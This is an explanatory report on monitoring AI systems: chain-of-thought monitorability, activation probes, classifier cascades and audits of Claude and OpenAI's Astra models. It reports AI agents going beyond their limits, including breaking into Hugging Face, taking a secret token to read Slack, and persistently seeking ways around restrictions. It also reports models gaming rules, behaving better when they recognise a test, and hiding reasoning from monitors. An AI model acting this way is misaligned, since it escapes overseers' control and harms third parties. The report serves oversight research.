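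Small samples caused a different error. When an intervention has no effect, the measured effect will still be above zero about half the time by chance, and the original method kept every problem where it was above zero. A monitor that found no trace of the intervention in these problems would get a low score, even though none existed. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep the problem, and the other 40% to calculate the score.

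The correction changed one of OpenAI's results. During a large reinforcement learning run, monitorability had appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. With the corrected method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score. The apparent fall is therefore not good evidence that the model learned to hide its reasoning, but the test also doesn't show that monitorability stayed high after that step.

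### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI found that monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. This fits the results on easy and hard clues, since longer reasoning puts more of the work in writing. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also helped, especially after short reasoning. The improvement came mainly from the new chain of thought the question produced, because the answers themselves revealed less.

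Reinforcement learning did less damage to monitorability than was feared in the joint paper. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI says that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

To study how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations rather than in its chain of thought. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor and could come close to the larger one's ability. But it took more compute to run and was slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed noticeably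 from the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be larger or smaller on other tasks.

### Whose method did the evidence favour?

Anthropic's study suggested that a chain of thought could omit what drove an answer, which was convenient for a company investing in circuit analysis. But as Zaman and Srivastava note, Chen and colleagues still valued chains of thought for monitoring, while warning against relying on them alone. The study's results also don't show that an attribution graph would have found the missing influence. The Anthropic researchers who signed the joint paper agreed that interpretability needed further breakthroughs before it could become a reliable, practical tool for overseeing agents. That view gives little support for preferring it in the short term.

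Google DeepMind's results suggested that reading the chain of thought works when a task is hard enough, which supported the simple methods its interpretability team recommended later that year. The results gave less support to relying on the chain of thought for behaviour that needs little reasoning, such as acting differently during a test.

OpenAI had the clearest interest in a favourable result because it already relied on chain-of-thought monitoring. It also designed the tests, chose the metric and trained most of the models. Its main finding favoured monitoring, but it published unfavourable results too, including a very low score on reasoning that flatters the user. Another was that larger models can be harder to monitor at the same level of ability, which is awkward for a company that sells large models and wants them to answer quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets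 and the code for the metric, so other researchers can check much of the work.

OpenAI also said that its evaluations could score monitors that read a model's internals, but its published comparison covered only monitors that read text. The comparison therefore shows that monitors do much better when they can read the chain of thought as well as the actions and answers, but it doesn't show whether the chain of thought is more informative than activations.

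## 2025 to 2026: what runs on live traffic and what stays an offline audit

A company that checks every conversation pays for each check, so a high cost per token can rule out a method. In an offline audit, researchers investigate a model before or after use. They examine far fewer cases and can spend much more on each.

### What each method adds to a token

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token performs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ per token. A linear probe on 10,000 activations needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or 2 × 10⁴ operations, which is a ten-millionth of the model's work. The probe adds so little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

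A monitor model has to process the text itself. If the main model has N active parameters, the monitor has M, and the monitor processes r tokens for each of the main model's, the monitor increases computation by rM/N. A monitor with 10 billion parameters that reads everything once therefore adds 10% to a main model with 100 billion active parameters. Rereading adds much more. If an agent takes 50 actions of 1,000 tokens each and the monitor starts again from the beginning after every action, the monitor reads 1,275,000 tokens to check a 50,000-token record, so r is 25.5 and the increase is 255%. A company can avoid most of this by saving the monitor's earlier computation, though any reasoning the monitor writes also counts towards r.

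| Method | Added operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on 10,000 activations | 2 × 10⁴ | 0.00001% |
| Probe that passes 5% of the text to a 10-billion-parameter monitor | 10⁹ | 0.5% |
| 10-billion-parameter monitor, reading everything once | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10% |
| Monitor as large as the model, reading everything once | 2 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| 10-billion-parameter monitor, rereading after each of 50 actions | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 255% |

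Circuit analysis is too slow to include in this table. An attribution graph requires a trained replacement model, and an analyst may need one to two hours to understand the graph for a single token. At one hour per token, 1,000 tokens would take about half a working year. Training-data attribution is also on a different scale. For the example model, computing gradients for 5 billion training tokens would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, as much as serving 15 billion tokens, although one pass can be used to answer many questions.

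Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for Google's open Gemma 3 models. It estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

These figures leave out the cost of labelling examples for a probe and retraining it for each new model, which a prompted monitor avoids.

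### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that an ordinary probe beat sparse-autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work on making probes reliable enough for a commercial model. The probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

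The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of prompts, including some of up to about a million tokens. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted as a classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
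|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest token scores | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 3.94% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe, using the highest-scoring window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
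| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and the other 900,000 tokens in the prompt score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, so the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.

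Using only the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. In the test, a probe that used the highest scores flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average as its score. Averaging makes one stray token less likely to produce a high score, while a harmful sentence can still do so by filling a window. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, partly because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models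 to write and improve programs, search for new designs. Its best probe performed about as well as the selected one.

Even with windows, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. A probe learns whatever patterns separate harmful from harmless prompts in its training data, and those patterns may be weak when the same request takes another form. Flash, which was trained on far more varied text, missed about half as many attacks of each kind. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

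The selected probe's overall error score was fairly close to Flash's, at 2.64% against 2.04%, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe can score well and still miss many attacks. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, and the probes could catch real attacks at a quite different rate.

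### Cheap checks first

Because attacks are rare, most of a probe's flags will be wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, so the probe is too unreliable to block requests on its own. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every request and passes some to one that uses more.

Kramár and colleagues' system accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. A cascade of the probe and Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In the version they highlight, 8% of prompts went to Flash. Beyond a certain share, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. Most of the differences between cascades were within the margin of error, so the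 saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic arrived at a similar design by trying to reduce the cost of language-model classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described a system that protected Claude with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Testers later found attacks that neither classifier could recognise from its own half of the exchange. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt, which made attacks harder but raised the cost of the safeguards by half.

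Anthropic then put a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier. That model sent only about 10% of traffic on to the classifier, but because it had to read everything, it used 77% of the system's compute. The final version replaces it with a linear probe, which removes most of that compute. The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the model writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

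The probe has to score a reply before it is complete, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score *z*ₜ at each position, then multiply the error there by exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ), where the sum covers all positions. A position with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. Rating the opening paragraph as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

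Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic from 1 December 2025 in a "shadow" deployment, in which classifiers score conversations without controlling the replies. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier and 3.5% of the computation of the first-generation design. If that design still added 23% to the cost of serving the model, the new system would add about 0.8%.

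There is weaker evidence that the new system is also harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At the older rate, that many attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, but would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The system also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its refusal rate is not comparable with the error rates for Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes.

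### OpenAI's monitoring of its agents

OpenAI has also used activation classifiers against cyberattacks since GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In higher-risk uses, these classifiers can pause a reply while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. Activation classifiers also help screen conversations by topic, and a language model trained on OpenAI's safety rules examines those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

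OpenAI relies on monitors that read text to catch agents that exceed their instructions. It first monitored its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and many of its training runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why it then extended monitoring from single actions to whole sessions. During limited internal use, a model built to work for very long periods kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. Each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved. The company paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened.

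OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its computing environment. The command timed out before it ran, but another reader might consider it more serious than OpenAI did. OpenAI does not give the number of sessions or the detection rate, so the test is only modest evidence of how often the monitor works.

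In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all internal use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, including training and evaluation, and set it to alert staff who can stop the work. It added similar monitoring for customers when it released Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the customer monitor reads the chain of thought, the actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It can pause or end a conversation, but because it runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. It doesn't cover one older programming interface in which Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, it can raise an alert but cannot link separate steps or stop the conversation automatically.

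OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers has a "significant compute cost". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems. Neither gives a figure. In the example above, a monitor a tenth the size of the model adds 10% to compute if it reads everything once, which would be a large expense for a company with OpenAI's traffic.

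OpenAI probably accepts this drawback because whether an agent's action counts as misbehaviour depends on what the user asked for. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what one user requested but destroy another user's work. A language model can compare the action with the instructions, and its developers can change the rules by editing a prompt. A probe would need labelled examples covering many combinations of actions and instructions, and it could not explain to the user why it had stopped the work.

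The system card also gives flag rates from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks by its employees, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the final turn while another language model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor graded the severity of misbehaviour in each turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

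| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |

In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference between the levels matters for staffing, because people can review 34 serious flags, but 13.62% of the tasks is more than 7,000. The figures are rates of flags, not of confirmed misbehaviour. The monitor also judged the agents largely by their chains of thought, so a model that wrote less about what it was doing could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

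### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during an audit

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Researchers repeated tests of misaligned behaviour while steering the model's activations away from a direction associated with being evaluated. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

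The result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in those tests depended on recognising that they were tests. The 8% depends on how strongly the researchers steered and how difficult the tests were, so it does not estimate how often Claude misbehaves with customers. Steering can also disrupt other parts of a model's computation, so an increase in bad behaviour may have more than one cause. Even so, the result made the original score of 0% much less reassuring, and neither a behavioural test nor a chain of thought without warning signs would have revealed the problem so directly.

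The audit needed only a direction in the activations and a way to rerun the tests, without an attribution graph, and Google DeepMind's team cited it in its case for simple methods. The method has no obvious use on live traffic, since it is meant to show how the model behaves when it does not treat the situation as a test.

### Turning activations into words

To use steering, a researcher has to decide which concept to look for. Some newer methods translate activations into text and let the researcher see what comes up. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. It produces a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more inclined to say, either immediately or later. The calculation has four steps:

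1. Take the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and compute how a small change in it would alter the final layer at the same position and at every later one. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 varied prompts, which gives one matrix, *J*ℓ, for each layer.
3. For a new activation, compute softmax(W_U norm(*J*ℓ *h*)). W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling.
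4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top few.

A Jacobian from one prompt mostly reflects what the model is about to do with a concept in that prompt. Averaging across prompts removes much of this prompt-specific effect and leaves the model's general tendency to put the concept into words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix W_U directly to a middle layer, as if that layer used the same coordinates as the last one. This often gives meaningless results in earlier layers.

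When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted. As the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this content with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

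The audit results are closer to what a safety team needs. In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that did not appear in the model's output. Sometimes it showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour not seen before. This agrees with the earlier steering result, which used a different method to find the relevant directions. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, but that test was easier because the researchers already knew what the model had learned.

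Another experiment suggests that these words reflect something the model uses. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

The Jacobian lens needs so little computation that it can run far more often than an attribution graph. For the example model, with 10,000 numbers in the residual stream and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, reading one layer takes about 4.2 × 10⁹ operations, or 2% of those needed to process the token. A company that wanted to watch for one word could compute that word's direction in advance and use it much like a linear probe, without collecting labelled examples. False alarms would be a serious problem, though,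 because a representation of "fake" may mean that the model suspects a test or that the user is asking about counterfeit handbags.

The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the space it covers.

Circuit analysis played little part in any of these results. The deployed systems use probes and language-model classifiers, the Sonnet 4.5 audit used steering, and the Jacobian lens relies on average effects across many prompts, which researchers then test by changing the activations. A circuit might explain how Claude comes to represent a situation as fake, but an auditor mainly needs to know whether that representation changes Claude's behaviour. The auditor can test this with steering in an afternoon,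 even if the model has no replacement network.

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes using the model's internals to help block misuse, but its case that the model is aligned is based on behaviour in tests and on chains of thought. OpenAI says it is confident in the release because Astra adheres more closely to security and safety restrictions. It also found Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, and is now investigating activation monitoring as an alternative.

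## 2026: OpenAI's reasoning text becomes harder to monitor

Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail if a model learns to control what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published reassuring results from a test of this ability, which it calls CoT controllability. By September its newest model scored many times higher.

### Thirteen models with little control

OpenAI built the test, CoT-Control, from more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The instruction might be to use only lowercase letters, to avoid certain words from the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

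The 13 reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had usually understood it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction.

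Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, partly because they had more chances to slip. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and its slips are independent, it will get through 20 sentences without a slip 82% of the time and through 200 sentences 13% of the time. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten while it trained on maths. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the effect tapered off.

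The instructions are only a stand-in for what worries safety researchers. A model might be able to write in lowercase but unable to leave out a plan, or the reverse. OpenAI acknowledged that a better test would check whether models that pursue bad aims of their own accord can hide those aims. It concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. It didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, so it promised to report them in future system cards as an early warning.

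### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A log of commands shows what the agents broke into but not why, because an agent trying to steal the answers to a test may run the same commands as one trying to find out how the test works. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the evaluation's scoring.

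Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, led that group's part of the inquiry. He wrote that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts would have greatly hampered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

The incident is weaker evidence that monitoring works as a live safeguard. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that many people have since argued that OpenAI could have stopped the attack much sooner with better monitoring of the chains of thought. The reasoning text was available, but no monitor led anyone to act on it in time. OpenAI responded by monitoring far more of its agents' work, which made it more dependent on their reasoning text shortly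 before a model arrived that wrote less of it.

### Astra's scores

OpenAI released the system card for that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Because long chains of thought are harder to control, OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported.

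In one example, OpenAI gave the three models a physics question and told them to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to comply, but never did. Sol switched to mathematical symbols, apparently to get around the rule. Astra followed the instruction throughout. All three answered the question correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own tests before the release:

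| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the instruction, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed the instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. AISI measured it on competition maths, making the models answer without writing out any steps. Astra's time horizon was half an hour, with all the reasoning done in its activations. AISI warned that it had little time for the work and that the figure may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors' and had more unclear phrases, although a reader could generally follow it.

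These are measures of ability. OpenAI also ran the monitorability evaluations it had introduced in December 2025, with Sol as the monitor, to see how much Astra's reasoning reveals when nobody asks it to hide anything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, both when the monitor read only the chain of thought and when it read everything. This was mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, so they left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the gap disappeared for the longer ones.

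Comparing reasoning texts of equal length is a good way to find the cause, but it understates the practical loss. A monitor has to work with whatever the model writes, and with both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

Length doesn't explain everything. In one test on health questions, the researchers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, and its chain of thought then gave what looked like an independent reason for the new answer. Anthropic's hint experiments found the same pattern in 2025. But Astra's final answers in the health test acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did. Astra also scored higher than Sol overall when the monitor saw only actions and answers, though in one test of covert wrongdoing it scored better only because it hid what it had done less skilfully.

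OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. But when researchers gave it coding work along with secret maths problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens of output to solve, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time it solved one. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide a long calculation inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. That matches what Korbak and colleagues had argued about hard tasks. This limit offers less protection as models become able to do more without writing, and AISI's measurements suggest that Astra can do much more without writing than Sol can.

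In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, but didn't tell it to hide anything. Astra wrote substantially less than it did without that remark, and a monitor limited to the chain of thought missed some of the attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions caught them all, which OpenAI found unsurprising because the actions were so incriminating.

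### Recurrent depth

Two days before the system card appeared, the news site *The Information* had offered an explanation. It cited an anonymous source who said that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through every layer once. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, works like this:

1. The first layers turn the token into activations, as usual.
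2. A block of middle layers processes those activations.
3. The block's output goes back to the start of the same block, which processes it again with the same weights. This can happen several times.
4. The last layers turn the result into a probability for each possible next token.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 twice. Each token then goes through 100 layers' worth of processing, but the developer stores the weights of only 60. An ordinary 100-layer model would need two-thirds more weights. The loop also adds two-thirds to the computation for each token, so it reduces the computation for an answer only if the model writes fewer tokens. If the looped model needs half as many, the total falls by about 17%. Hashim describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

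The loop also moves reasoning out of the text, because a result from a late layer can go straight back to an earlier one without first becoming a written token. If a problem has 600 steps, each dependent on the one before, and a layer can do one step, the ordinary 60-layer model has to write at least 10 tokens, and the looped one only 6. With enough loops, a model might write nothing until it had finished. Researchers call this unwritten reasoning "neuralese".

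OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the report was "confused". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down long chains of steps. In the example above, doubling the depth would halve the minimum number of tokens from 10 to 5. But this limit applies only to the number of consecutive steps. A better-trained model may do more in each step or know a shortcut, which would help explain how Astra's time horizon without text could be more than eight times Sol's.

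In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the changes in controllability. This statement covered how well Astra can shape its reasoning text, not how much it can do without any text, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* presented it as a denial that architecture had caused the loss of monitorability. Yet OpenAI's own explanation for the lower monitorability was that Astra seemed less inclined to put its reasoning into words and had less need to, and recurrent depth does reduce that need.

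Critics worried about the precedent as much as about Astra. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim explains that some researchers want a norm under which no company gives up monitorability for performance, so even a small loss matters to them. If one leading company gives up some monitorability and gains from it, its rivals will find it harder to avoid doing the same. This objection still holds despite Pachocki's figure, because a developer that has doubled the depth once can do so again.

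Some OpenAI staff were alarmed by the results, but the company still began selling access to Astra. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, wrote that he was "deeply worried" and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. Micah Carroll, who leads work there on preparing for self-improving AI, called for laboratories to agree on bounds for monitorability. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to The Stack, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

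### The November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, gave a more general account of the problem. The researchers measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it controls the chain of thought it writes, both of which are relevant to monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that they studied changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. They found effects at four points in a model's development, some of which differ from what OpenAI had reported earlier.

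| Part of development | Effect reported in November | Earlier OpenAI results |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Better prediction of text improves reasoning without a chain of thought | At the same level of ability, larger models could be harder to monitor (December 2025) |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought | Architecture did not explain Astra's higher controllability (September 2026) |
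| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability | Controllability fell more than tenfold in a small open model (March 2026) |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability | Not tested in the March study |

Perplexity, the measure for pretraining, describes how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. For a text of *n* tokens it is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

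Lower perplexity would plausibly go with better silent reasoning because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may give a calculation followed directly by its result, and a model can predict that result confidently only if it works it out within its layers. A model that learns to fill more of these gaps needs to write out fewer steps later. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that lower perplexity and better silent reasoning are strongly correlated, and asked every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures.

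The timing also fits. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports figures that Pachocki released in November for the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz worked out from the same release that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, differed little, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. During those years OpenAI's progress came mostly from teaching models to reason in writing, which gave monitors more to read. Once pretraining began to improve again, models could do more without writing out their reasoning. The match is suggestive, but OpenAI changed many things at once, and Mowshowitz notes that the scores are hard to compare because models divide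 text into tokens differently.

The finding on architecture makes OpenAI's September position less reassuring. The two are consistent, because the September position was about controllability and the finding is about reasoning without text. But architecture does contribute to the problem in general, and readers could have taken the system card to mean that it doesn't. Recurrent depth may still have contributed little to Astra's results, with better pretraining contributing most.

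The results on reinforcement learning seem inconsistent. The March results linked more of it to less control by the model over its chain of thought, while the November results suggested that it could increase control. There are two possible explanations, both speculative. The small model in the March study trained only on maths problems, whereas commercial models also train on tasks that require following instructions, and this habit may spread to their chain of thought. Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect if the data includes reasoning that an earlier model had already tidied up.

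If a software error passed the reasoning to a grader that should see only the answer, it could have the same effect as deliberately training against a monitor. A developer therefore has to check its training systems as well as its policy.

OpenAI concluded from the two measures that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. It called both measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia adds that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. The conclusion is still striking because OpenAI had built more of its safety work on this method than the other laboratories had. Shorter reasoning costs less and gives customers faster answers, so the company has a commercial reason to let the trend continue.

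### Can training restore monitorability?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues, 2026) offers some grounds for optimism. It describes a stage added after ordinary training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The reward is based on mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about what the model will do. If a model is equally likely to refuse a request or comply with it, there is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought makes a reader 90% sure which it will do, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain of thought has supplied about 0.53 bits.

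The method improved monitorability in all three models it was tested on. Each model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, one after it learned to compress its reasoning, one after being trained against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method uses no monitor or labels, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular judge.

This training method, however, puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI had committed to avoiding. A chain of thought can also predict an action without revealing the motive. If an agent writes that it will edit the test file and then does so, its reasoning predicts the action well, even if the agent never mentions wanting to avoid fixing the bug. OpenAI says it is working on training that encourages monitorability without teaching models to obscure their reasoning, and this method is one possible approach.

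### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

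A result from AISI raised doubts about that combination. AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of GPT-6 Astra committing violations in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

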